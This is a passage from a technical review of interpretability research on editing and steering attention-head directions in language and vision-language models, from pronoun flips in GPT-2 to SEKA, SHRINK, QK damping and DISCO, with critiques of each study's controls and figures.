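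Without this shift, the unamplified edit would have left both groups close to a tie, with average logit differences of about −0.2 and +0.1. The flip rates would then probably have been much closer together than 83.5% and 4.7%.

The edit closes about half the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The score of "he" minus the score of "she" averages +2.53 on "he" prompts and −2.84 on "she" prompts, a gap of about 5.4, and the swap closes 2.7 of it. If the edit really involved only four directions, their direct contribution to the output accounts for half of the model's preference for the right pronoun. That is a lot for so few directions, and it is stronger evidence than the 100% flip rates. The other half must come from elsewhere in the model. Doubling the edit artificially makes up for the missing half, which is why the answers reverse much more reliably at twofold scale.

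### Swapping only some of the directions

In two further experiments, Ahmad and colleagues swapped only the masculine directions on "he" prompts and only the feminine directions on "she" prompts.

| Scale | Masculine only: "he" flipped to "she" | Logit difference | Feminine only: "she" flipped to "he" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | +0.60 | 2.8% | +2.05 |
| 2 | 43.0% | −0.44 | 12.3% | +0.35 |
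| 5 | 100% | −3.53 | 99.1% | −4.75 |
| 10 | 100% | −8.60 | 100% | −13.04 |
| 15 | 100% | −13.50 | 100% | −20.73 |
| 20 | 100% | −18.15 | 100% | −27.59 |

Neither set of directions flips many answers at its natural strength. At first, each extra unit of scale shifts the logit difference by about 1.0 for the masculine directions and 1.7 for the feminine ones, which add up to the 2.7 of the full swap. The ratio between these shifts is close to what we would expect from the four likely directions, whose values of σ times the activation difference add up to 8.6 for the masculine pair and 14.4 for the feminine pair.

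Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions "contribute additively". But their method adds the edits together as vectors and then applies a linear map, so apart from the final normalisation, the effects would be additive even if the directions interacted strongly inside the model.

The paper's summary of these experiments also contains an inconsistency. It lists the logit difference before and after the twentyfold edit, along with the change. For the full swaps, the three numbers agree. For the masculine directions, the difference goes from +2.53 to −18.15, a change of −20.68, but the paper gives −21.38. For the feminine directions, it goes from +2.84 to −27.59, a change of −30.43, but the paper gives −19.93. The printed changes make the masculine directions look slightly stronger, but judging by the logit differences before and after the edit, the feminine ones are about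 one and a half times as strong.

### What amplification does to the evidence

A logit difference of +2.53 means that the model favours "he" over "she" by about 13 to 1. The unamplified edit changes the odds to 3 to 1 for "she". Scaling the edit by twenty gives a difference of −42.31, or odds of more than a billion billion to one for "she". The unedited model shows no preference close to this strong on this task. Even on prompts about women, it favours "she" by an average logit difference of only 2.84.

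The effect would be larger without the final normalisation. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that this step divides the residual vector by its scale before the unembedding is applied, so a larger edit also increases the divisor. At twentyfold scale, the logit difference on "he" prompts was −42. It would have reached about −53 if it had kept falling at its initial rate. The gap suggests that the normalisation shrank everything else in the residual vector by about a fifth.

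Flips at high amplification are weak evidence that the model uses these directions. If adding v raises "she" relative to "he" at all, adding enough of it will put "she" ahead. This is probably true even of L11.H7.SV0, whose activation barely distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. A 100% flip rate at fivefold scale therefore mainly confirms what the word lists already suggested about v. The unamplified swap is a better test because it uses activations that occur on real prompts.

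None of the four experiments includes a control with random directions, or with directions that have gendered word lists but low mask values. Side effects are also unclear. The published procedure records the score of "they" alongside the scores of the two pronouns, but the results tables omit it. The tables also don't show whether the edited model still handles other kinds of text normally.

### Why later layers cannot respond

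The swapped directions belong to heads in layers 9 to 11, but the edit enters the residual stream only after layer 11. The heads in layers 10 and 11 have already run by then, so their outputs can't change in response to the edit to head 9.7, as they otherwise could. The procedure also takes the activations of L10.H9.SV0 and the others from the unedited run, so a swap in layer 9 can't affect them.

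The experiment therefore measures only each direction's direct contribution to the logits. If the same change were made inside the heads, later layers could lower the flip rate by compensating for the change, as they sometimes do after a disturbance, or raise it by adding to the swapped signal. The claim that these directions "directly control" the pronoun is fair for the last step from residual stream to logits, but much less certain for the model as a whole.

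### Similar edits in other models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the pronoun flip on a larger language model. Ahmad and colleagues list larger and instruction-tuned models as an open question.

*Observable Propagation* (2023) studied the same gendered-pronoun task in GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about ten times the size of the GPT-2 model, using feature vectors derived from the weights instead of singular directions. The vectors for predicting subject pronouns ("he", "she") were very similar to those for object pronouns ("him", "her"), which suggests that the model uses the same features for both. This fits the GPT-2 word lists, where the two forms appear together. The finding makes a similar flip plausible in the larger model, but doesn't show that editing four directions would be enough.

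Other researchers use singular directions in larger models for different purposes. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) projects OV directions onto the vocabulary to study what heads do in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* measures how much singular directions in the MLP layers contribute directly to predictions across the GPT-2 family. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) does edit attention weights. It adjusts singular values and rotates singular vectors in W_O and in the MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. It aims to steer honesty, and it learns the changes through training instead of swapping a few chosen directions.

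The closest comparison comes from image classification, where Gentile and colleagues edited the singular values of OV matrices in CLIP. They used a language model to pick out directions whose descriptions referred to backgrounds, then set those singular values to zero. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures that show birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat, this raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing the same number of random singular values instead lowered the original figures to 72.0% and 45.1%.

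Unlike the pronoun flip, this experiment changes the weights permanently, uses an edit that doesn't depend on the right answer for each image, and includes a random control. The edit's effects can also pass through later layers when the edited head isn't in the last one. Working with single directions helped modestly, though, because removing whole heads had already raised the worst group's accuracy to 68.0%.

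The same approach was much less effective at suppressing violent and sexual content. Gentile and colleagues zeroed the directions linked to these themes and measured how often the model retrieved the matching safe item for an unsafe query. The score rose from 29.3 to 29.5 for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 for image queries, while a CLIP model trained for this purpose scored 46.3 and 62.3.

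## Redirecting attention by editing query-key directions

The pronoun edit added a vector to the residual stream after the last layer, where each extra unit of scale changed the logit difference by a roughly constant amount. Redirecting attention is harder because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the same edit can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another.

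### What softmax does to an edit

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If one query-key (QK) direction contributes 2.5, 0.5 and 0 to those scores, removing it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. If the direction instead adds 2 to every score, removing it leaves 1, −1 and −2, and the weights don't change, however large the direction's singular value is.

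Removing the useful direction reduced the first token's lead but didn't put another token ahead. Reversing the direction would give scores of −2, 0 and 0, and weights of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The first token would lose nearly all its attention, but the other two would tie. To send attention to one chosen token, an edit has to give that token a higher score than every other token the head can attend to.

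Changing a single token's score is also limited because it doesn't change the other tokens' weights relative to one another. If we lower the first score from 3 to 1 and leave the others alone, the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The second token still gets 2.7 times as much attention as the third. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, make this point about attention sinks, the tokens that absorb a head's spare attention. Weakening the sink frees attention for the other tokens but doesn't change the proportions in which they share it.

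The effect of an edit also depends on the query. Doubling σ raises a token's score when the query's and key's activations have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs are opposite. The same edit can therefore increase attention to a word from one query position and decrease it from another.

Redirecting attention changes the output only if the head then copies something useful. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes attempts to edit attention so that a trigger token would promote a chosen target. Editing only the value was rarely enough, because the trigger receives an average over all the positions the head attends to. Across twelve token pairs, five depths and five edit strengths, 1% of edits to the layer's quietest channel worked without side effects elsewhere. Using the head with the sharpest attention raised this to 8%. The successful edits changed the query and key as well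 as the value.

### Finding the direction that the mover head reads

The founding experiment on redirecting attention with singular directions is in *Talking Heads*. Merullo and colleagues studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small, where the S-inhibition heads make the name mover heads attend less to the repeated name. They asked which output-value (OV) directions of the inhibition heads carry this signal to mover head 9.9.

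They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly one head's output can affect a later head:

composition = ‖OV · QK‖ / (‖OV‖ ‖QK‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads the score was too noisy to use, and pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. So Merullo and colleagues replaced the full OV matrix with one singular direction at a time. For a single direction σuvᵀ, the formula reduces to

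composition = ‖vᵀ · QK‖ / ‖QK‖

Because the singular value cancels, this search measures only how strongly the mover head's QK matrix responds to v, not how strongly the inhibition head writes along v.

One direction in each inhibition head now stood out. In head 8.6, direction 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the head's average. In the three most influential heads, the important direction did not have the largest singular value. The labels count from zero, so 8.10.1 has the second-largest singular value in its head, 8.6.2 the third-largest and 7.9.6 the seventh-largest.

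### Switching between two names

Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score to measure the effect of editing these directions. The score is the mover head's attention weight on the correct name (Mary) minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name (John). It is 1 if all the attention goes to Mary, −1 if it all goes to John, and 0 if they get equal amounts.

Setting the singular value of the best-scoring direction to zero, in one head at a time, usually cut the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, though it had little effect in head 7.3. These changes are modest, but three other inhibition heads were still working normally each time, and removing a direction tends to understate its importance in this task.

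A second test kept only one direction in each inhibition head, four out of 256 in total, and removed the rest. Keeping the directions with the highest composition scores left an inhibition score of about 0.3, nearly half the intact model's 0.7. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values left only 0.04, so choosing by singular value would have discarded almost all of the signal for this behaviour.

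Scaling had a much clearer effect than removal. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of v from direction 8.10.1 and ran 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with it second. Multiples at one end of the range shifted the attention of the mover head, 9.9, away from the first name, and multiples at the other end shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. Changing one number was therefore enough to switch the name that head 9.9 attended to. The same test on random heads or unrelated directions had no such effect.

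This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the inhibition signal depends more on a name's position than on which name it is. They inverted the signal by replacing the full outputs of four heads. Here one direction controlled the mover head's attention, although attending to a name isn't the same as predicting it.

None of these edits touched the mover head's QK matrix. They changed what an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and so changed the mover head's query. Adding αv at the final position changes its score for each token by

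α · vᵀ · QK · x_keyᵀ

apart from layer normalisation. The edit works because this product differs between the first name and the second.

### High scores without control

A high composition score doesn't guarantee that a direction will steer attention. The direction in the earlier layers with the highest composition score for head 9.9 was 8.3.0, the strongest direction of a head that isn't part of the known IOI circuit. Removing that direction changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

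Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After a sentence about a book, it gave the word "book" about 35% of its attention if the last verb was "reading", but only about 5% if the verb didn't fit. Merullo and colleagues tried to pass this preference to the mover head by adding −1,000 times the output vector of 8.3.0 to the residual stream. The mover head's attention to the expected word rose from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. The test itself may be part of the problem, because in a phrase like "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to the last word, while a head copying the phrase should start with the first.

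The search also worked better for some connections than for others. Two directions of a head that detects repeated tokens, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, stood out as inputs to the inhibition heads' values. Adding or subtracting them at one of the names changed which name the mover head avoided. But Merullo and colleagues found no such channel into a later head's keys.

Researchers looked for a single direction that carries the signal from one head to a later head's keys, using a well-known pair. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token and writes a signal that head 5.5, an induction head, reads through its keys. This lets head 5.5 continue a repeated pattern, so after "A B … A" it attends to B. No single direction of head 4.11 stood out. Since this pair is the only published example, we can't tell whether such signals are generally spread over many directions or whether this pair is unusual.

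In Pythia-160M, a single direction dominated the signal of the one inhibition head found. Adding this direction from the fully trained model to earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. The effect is therefore not limited to GPT-2.

### Three directions for a list

With two names, a head needs only one number to indicate which name to avoid. Merullo and colleagues also tested longer lists. In their task, one sentence lists several objects to buy, a second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

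Scaling one direction could send the mover head's attention to the first or last object, but not to those in between. A further experiment varied three directions together (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10) and recorded which object got the most attention at every combination of 21 values for each, or 9,261 settings per list length. Each position in the list had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these values. As the lists grew, new regions appeared like slices of a pie, and all the regions narrowed.

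Setting the three directions to a point in the region for the correct position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. This shows that the directions affect the model's answers as well as its attention, but the edit isn't a usable fix because choosing the region requires knowing where the answer is.

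At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, and the edit helped less. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this crowding is why GPT-2 struggles with long lists. The drop in the edit's benefit fits that explanation, but the unedited model already makes mistakes with three objects, when the regions are large. Much of its difficulty must come from failing to reach the right region, and it also has a strong bias towards the last object. Even with the index set correctly, the model was wrong 14% of the time with three objects.

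Larger models also get worse as lists grow, though more slowly. Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that larger models use the same three-dimensional index or that scale can't solve the problem.

### Amplifying the keys of highlighted text

Work published in 2026 edits queries and keys directly. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, wanted to make a model pay more attention to a passage that the user marks. Their method, SEKA, multiplies part of the marked tokens' key vectors before the head computes its scores. It works as follows:

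1. They write pairs of short contexts and questions. The model reads each context alone, after a relevant question and after an irrelevant one.
2. In each key head, they record the key vectors of the answer's tokens under the three conditions: h, h⁺ and h⁻.
3. They compute Ω⁺ = hᵀh⁺/n and Ω⁻ = hᵀh⁻/n, where n is the number of tokens, and take the SVD of each.
4. The projection P⁺ keeps the strongest directions of Ω⁺, enough to reach a chosen share γ of the sum of its singular values. P⁻ keeps the weak directions of Ω⁻ that remain after the same cut.
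5. They select the heads whose keys differ most between relevant and irrelevant questions.
6. When the model runs, they replace the key k of each marked token in those heads with k′ = k + ½(g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k).

g⁺ and g⁻ control the strength of the edit. If g⁻ is zero, the edit multiplies the part of the key inside the chosen subspace by 1 + g⁺/2 and leaves the rest unchanged. The subspace's directions come from the SVD of key vectors recorded on text, not of the QK weights, so their singular values measure how the keys vary together.

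AdaSEKA, a second version, chooses the subspace for each prompt. It has four sets of directions, learned from four datasets, and weights each set by how well the last token's query q matches its five strongest directions:

weight ∝ Σ σᵢ(q·uᵢ)

The sign of a singular vector u is arbitrary, but reversing it changes the sign of q·u in the formula. Unless something else fixes the signs, AdaSEKA's weights depend partly on which signs the SVD software returns.

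Li and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 base models. Prompts in CounterFact, one of their benchmarks, give an old fact, then a new one that contradicts it, and then ask a question about it. The score is the share of prompts on which the model gives the first token of the new fact a higher probability than the first token of the old one. They compared these methods with others, including putting asterisks around the new fact and PASTA, which rescales attention weights after they are computed.

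| Model | Unedited | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 92.5 | 63.1 |

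SEKA almost always made the model prefer the new fact. But in four of the five models, random directions produced most of the same gain. In Qwen3-4B, they raised the score by 50 points, compared with 54 for the learned directions. For that model, the result is mostly evidence that strengthening the keys of the right tokens in suitable heads works, and much weaker evidence about which directions to strengthen.

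A likely reason is that a random projection onto r of d dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction r/d of every query-key product. Adding the projected key back therefore resembles multiplying the marked token's scores by a constant. The learned subspaces may do something similar, since the chosen values of γ went as high as 0.998, and at that value the subspace could contain most of the key's dimensions. If P⁺ kept all of them, SEKA would only make the marked keys longer.

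The choice of directions mattered more in other cases. Gemma 3 12B scored only 63.1 on CounterFact with random directions. On a task that asks the model to replace "he" and "she" with "they", Qwen3-4B scored 93.1 unedited and 90.4 with random directions. Its score fell to 42.0 when Li and colleagues used random directions and also stopped selecting heads.

SEKA wasn't consistently the best method outside CounterFact. On the same pronoun task, it raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 41.3 to 81.5, but AdaSEKA reached 93.8. Simply marking text with asterisks scored slightly higher than SEKA on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. In a test that asks for a person's occupation after a biography, PASTA scored 94.7 on Gemma 3 12B and SEKA scored 93.0.

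Li and colleagues also gave the Qwen3 models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Strengthening the middle passages raised accuracy there, and with carefully chosen heads there was little loss at the ends. Strengthening all 30 made the weakness in the middle slightly worse. We would expect this from softmax, because an edit that treats every passage alike doesn't favour the one with the answer.

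Speed is SEKA's clearest advantage. Efficient implementations of attention such as FlashAttention never store the full table of attention weights, so they don't work with methods like PASTA that edit it. In a test on Qwen3-8B, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run and AdaSEKA added 0.27 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory.

### Directions that relevant and irrelevant text share

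The strongest directions of Ω⁺ needn't have anything to do with relevance. Keys may vary along them in the same way whatever the question is. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, therefore take the SVD of the difference between the two matrices:

Ω⁺ − Ω⁻ = hᵀ(h⁺ − h⁻)/n

A direction that contributes equally to both matrices cancels. This is the same idea as the contrastive covariance method of Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, applied only to keys. The method also gives each head a continuous weight instead of switching it on or off.

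On the occupation task, the change raised Qwen3-8B's score from 88.7 with SEKA to 89.6, but Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower than it had with SEKA. CounterFact left almost no room for improvement. The largest gain was on the pronoun task with Gemma 3 4B, whose score rose from 81.5 to 89.1, or to 90.2 when Ge and colleagues also edited the values.

The PRISM-Δ paper reports that its method matches or beats the best existing method on 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, excluding AdaSEKA, which it compares separately. In tests by Li and colleagues, AdaSEKA scored higher than both versions of PRISM-Δ on the pronoun task in three of the five models.

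Editing the values was meant to strengthen what the marked tokens contribute once the model attends to them. It lowered accuracy on CounterFact and the occupation task in all five models, though Ge and colleagues found that it made the generated text more fluent than editing keys alone. Redirecting attention seems to have been enough for these tasks.

### When amplification lowers attention

SEKA and PRISM-Δ both scale a component that the marked token's key already has. Increasing that component raises the token's attention score only if its dot product with the query is positive. If the dot product is −2, doubling the component makes it −4, and the token receives less attention.

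The settings that Li and colleagues chose by validation suggest that this happens in practice. For Gemma 3 12B, the best gain on the pronoun task was −0.5, which shrinks the "relevant" component. In the same model, AdaSEKA did best on CounterFact with a gain of −5, though the arbitrary signs in its weights could also explain that. Either way, we can't assume that strengthening a direction associated with relevance makes a head attend to it more.

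Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of sign directly in four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took the key k_s of the attention sink, usually the first token, and scaled it to length one to get a direction u. In ordinary tokens, they multiplied the component of the key along u by a factor a:

k′ = k + (a − 1)(k·u)u

This changes the token's score by (a − 1)(k·u)(q·u), times the usual scale factor. Most of the queries at the end of the prompt had a positive component along u, so boosting should raise attention to tokens with a positive k·u and lower it for those with a negative one. On average, that happened in all four models, and the effect persisted through later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions perpendicular to u separated the two groups of tokens much less.

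They then used this direction to change how the tokens compete. Their method, SHRINK, removes a share β of the component along u from every key the head can see. For two tokens i and j, the log of their attention ratio changes by

−β(q·u)((k_j − k_i)·u)

again times the scale factor. The ratio changes whenever the two keys have different components along u, which lowering the sink's score alone can't achieve. SHRINK applies this only in heads that already give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question.

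Across nine benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 55.0% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 60.4% to 63.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 4B gained less than one point, and Gemma's score fell by 1.5 points on one benchmark. The scoring counted unfinished and ambiguous answers as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from more complete and clearer answers rather than better use of the image.

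### Subtracting the strongest query-key directions

Tiwari and colleagues remove the strongest QK directions from the middle layers of vision-language models to make them invent fewer objects. The edit is permanent and uses no text or images to choose the directions. For each head, the procedure is:

1. Form the matrix QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and compute its SVD.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by 1 − α. At α = 1, this removes those directions.
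3. Keep the key weights fixed and find the smallest change to W_Q that produces the new QK matrix.

Step 3 has a simple solution. For one direction, ignoring a small term that keeps the calculation numerically stable, it is

W_Q′ = W_Q − αu(uᵀW_Q)

The edit removes a share α of the component along u from the input before the head computes its query. When α = 1, that component has no effect on the query the head uses to direct its attention. The key-side vector v helps determine which u to remove, but doesn't appear in the final weight change.

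CHAIR measures invented objects by comparing the objects in a caption with those annotated in the image. Lower scores are better. The table gives the version the paper calls CHAIR_s, with α = 1.

| Model | Directions removed per head | Unedited | Strongest removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 31.44 | 28.56 | 31.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 | 33.81 | 33.23 | 33.97 |
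| Pixtral-12B | 3 | 34.14 | 33.81 | 34.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues report an average relative reduction of 4.0% in the hallucination rate. Most of it comes from Qwen, where the rate fell by 9%, compared with less than 2% in InternVL3 and 1% in Pixtral. The 95% confidence interval for Pixtral includes zero, although a second version of the measure showed a reliable improvement for that model. Tiwari and colleagues chose the number of directions for each model by its CHAIR score, which favours the edit. The main comparison includes no other method for reducing hallucination.

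At first sight, large singular values seem to matter, because removing the strongest directions helped in Qwen while removing random ones did almost nothing. In a related test on the symmetric part of Qwen's QK matrices (the part that gives the same score if two tokens swap roles), damping the three strongest directions lowered the rate by 2.17 points, and damping the three weakest had no measurable effect.

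But these comparisons use the same number of directions without controlling for the size of the change to the matrix. Three random directions out of 128 hold about 2% of the squared strength on average, and the three weakest hold less. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the strongest directions have a special role in hallucination or larger edits have larger effects. A fairer control would change the matrix by the same total amount along other directions.

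When Tiwari and colleagues applied the edit to Qwen's early layers or to all its layers, the captions collapsed and no longer contained any recognisable objects. CHAIR still improved by 28.81 points, because a caption with no objects can't contain invented ones. Editing the late layers made almost no difference. Editing the middle layers slightly increased the number of objects per caption, from 2.54 to 2.67, so the improvement there didn't come from mentioning fewer objects.

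Stronger edits to the middle layers further reduced invented objects but damaged other abilities. Removing six directions instead of three lowered Qwen's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 51.6 to 47.1. Reversing three directions (α = 2) lowered it to 43.8. At the recommended setting, the score stayed near 51. The evidence from MME, another general test, is less clear because the paper gives two scores, 2,293 and 2,344, for what appears to be the same edit. The unedited model scored 2,339.

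Editing Qwen increased attention to the image only in later, unedited layers, by about 0.4 percentage points per layer. Tiwari and colleagues found this by running the edited and unedited versions on identical text. In the edited layers, individual heads gained or lost up to 0.48 percentage points of attention to the image, but these changes cancelled out almost exactly. The measurements therefore don't fit the simple explanation that the edited heads attend more to the image.

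They argue that this small shift adds up over the roughly 200 tokens of a caption. This is plausible, but a check on individual words gave it little support. On fixed text, the edit barely changed the log-probability of invented objects (−0.004) and reduced the log-probability of objects actually in the image more (−0.049). The edit reduced hallucination in Qwen, but it is still unclear how.

### Keys shared between heads

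In GPT-2, every head has its own keys. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys to save memory. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each layer has 28 query heads and 4 key heads, so changing the keys for one query head also changes them for six others.

This is why Tiwari and colleagues put their whole edit into the query weights. SHRINK can do the same with activations. Removing part of u from every key gives the same scores as removing it from the query, because

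q·(k − β(k·u)u) = (q − β(q·u)u)·k

Zhu and colleagues can therefore edit one query head and leave the others in its group alone.

SEKA can't use this method because it has to strengthen some tokens and not others, and a change to the query affects the scores of every token. When Li and colleagues amplify a marked token's key, the change affects every query head that shares that key. If those heads' queries have different signs along the chosen direction, the same edit raises the token's score in some heads and lowers it in others.

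### Rotary positions

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) complicates QK edits because it gives each head a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their search, since without a single QK matrix they couldn't compute composition scores for the queries and keys of RoPE models.

Tiwari and colleagues take their directions from W_Q W_Kᵀ, the matrix at distance zero, and acknowledge that they don't model the rotation. W_Q′ removes u before the model rotates the query, so that component is missing at every distance. But u and v form a singular pair only at distance zero. Twenty tokens away, the same component would have matched a different key-side vector, and the edit removes that match too, even though no one has examined it.

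Zhu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by editing after the rotation, which makes their formula for the change in a score exact at any distance within the edited layer. But the direction is harder to interpret, because a word's key rotates with the word's position in the text. Its component along a fixed u can therefore change sign, so the same edit could weaken attention to the word in one sentence and strengthen it in the next.

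## Steering broad behaviours inside attention, and what it costs

Flipping a pronoun changes one token, and a method like SEKA strengthens attention to one marked passage. Broad behaviours such as truthfulness or power-seeking show up only across whole answers, to questions that may have little in common. Researchers who steer these behaviours inside attention heads have mostly taken their directions from the model's activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about the singular directions of the weights.

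### Steering queries and values

In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) add steering vectors to the queries and values of attention heads. They collect questions with answers that show a behaviour and questions with answers that don't, run the model on each example, and record every head's query and value at the last token. Each head's query steering vector is its average query over the examples with the behaviour minus its average over those without it. They compute the value steering vector the same way. As the model generates text, they add a multiple of these vectors at every token position, using a negative multiple to suppress the behaviour.

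Each steered head gets one direction for its queries, one for its values, or both. The method never takes the SVD of a weight matrix, so these directions need not align with the singular directions of the head's QK and OV matrices.

Because attention weights sum to one, adding αv to every value adds exactly αv to the head's output, whatever the head attends to. Adding αr to the query changes where the head attends. It multiplies the ratio of the attention on token i to the attention on token j by

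exp(α r·(k_i − k_j) / √d)

where d is the head dimension. If the exponent is 1, the ratio grows 2.7 times. Adding a fixed vector to every key has no effect, since it raises all of a query's scores equally. With rotary position embedding (RoPE), this holds only if the addition comes after the rotation. Torop and colleagues leave RoPE out of the derivation, and state that minor modifications would cover it.

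Torop and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four behaviours. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common myths, and scored the share of answers that were both true and informative. The other three behaviours were power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or change, tested here with questions that invite less helpful, honest or harmless behaviour). For these three, GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 1 to 4, and the researchers considered only steering strengths that left at most 3% of validation answers ungrammatical or incoherent.

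The table gives the scores from attempts to increase each behaviour. The comparison methods add similar vectors to the residual stream after a layer, to head outputs, or to the input of the attention layer.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | Residual stream | Head outputs | Attention input | Queries | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, power | 1.83 | 2.49 | 2.62 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 2.98 | 3.11 |
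| Llama, wealth | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.47 |
| Llama, corrigibility | 1.94 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 3.49 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 82.3 | 65.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemma, power | 1.62 | 2.57 | 2.27 | 2.61 | 1.73 | 2.57 | 2.70 |
| Gemma, wealth | 1.56 | 2.09 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| Gemma, corrigibility | 1.56 | 2.45 | 1.87 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
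| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 67.5 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 90.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 86.4 |

Steering both queries and values raised Llama's power-seeking rating by 1.28, compared with 0.66 for steering the residual stream and 0.79 for steering head outputs. The lead over steering the attention input was much smaller. Some variant of DISCO came first in 13 of 16 comparisons, which also include suppressing the behaviours and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

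Steering the attention input shifts queries and values by the same multiple (again ignoring RoPE), while DISCO can set the two separately. The models' text broke down at multiples three to eight times larger for queries than for values, so a shared multiple small enough for values is well below the limit for queries.

With Llama, value steering scored 83.1 on TruthfulQA and head-output steering scored 67.1. Adding a vector to a head's values is the same operation as adding it to the head's output, so the gap must come from the vectors, the choice of heads or the steering strength. Torop and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect the behaviours in a larger share of query and value spaces than of head outputs, which suggests that the vectors measured there are cleaner.

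Steering queries worked better than steering values when the prompt already contained the answer. With Llama on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, steering queries reached 84.4% and steering values 79.0%. On open-ended answers, steering values did better, scoring 83.1 against 65.8 for queries. Torop and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice prompts suit query steering because the model can attend to both answers in the prompt.

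### What a fixed vector can imitate

The contrast between queries and values also appears when researchers change weights instead of activations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to the model's frozen weights. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, compares rank-one LoRA updates with steering along a fixed direction in the residual stream.

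The proofs assume linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights and leaves out softmax. In the notation used so far, a head's output is then

output = Σ (x_query · QK · x_jᵀ)(x_j · OV) = x_query · QK · C · OV, with C = Σ x_jᵀx_j

The matrix C depends only on the tokens the head can see. Suppose we add a rank-one matrix abᵀ to one of the weight matrices. The output changes by

- (x_query · QK · C a) · bᵀW_O, if we add it to W_V
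- (x_query a) · bᵀW_Kᵀ · C · OV, if we add it to W_Q

In both lines, the bracket is a single number. After a change to W_V, that number multiplies bᵀW_O, which is the same vector for every text, so the output can only move back and forth along one direction. The same is true for W_O. After a change to W_Q, the number multiplies a vector that contains C, so the vector's direction depends on the text. Changing W_K has a similar result.

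For example, suppose an edit moves 0.2 of a head's attention from one token to another. If the head would write (1, 0) for the token that loses attention and (0, 1) for the one that gains it, the output changes by (−0.2, 0.2). In another text, where the head would write (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for those tokens, the same shift changes the output by (−0.4, 0).

Rescaling one singular direction is also a rank-one change, so a fixed vector in the residual stream can imitate the direction of an OV edit. It can imitate a QK edit only on texts where the resulting shifts point the same way. Adding a fixed vector to the query, as DISCO does, avoids this limit because the head turns that vector into a shift that depends on the text.

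Even an OV edit only partly matches an ordinary steering vector, which has the same size on every input. This difference seems to matter in practice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes rank-one interventions in which a learned rule sets the strength for each token, and they outperformed existing steering methods. They did worse than prompting on complex instructions, apparently because one direction couldn't represent everything in the instruction.

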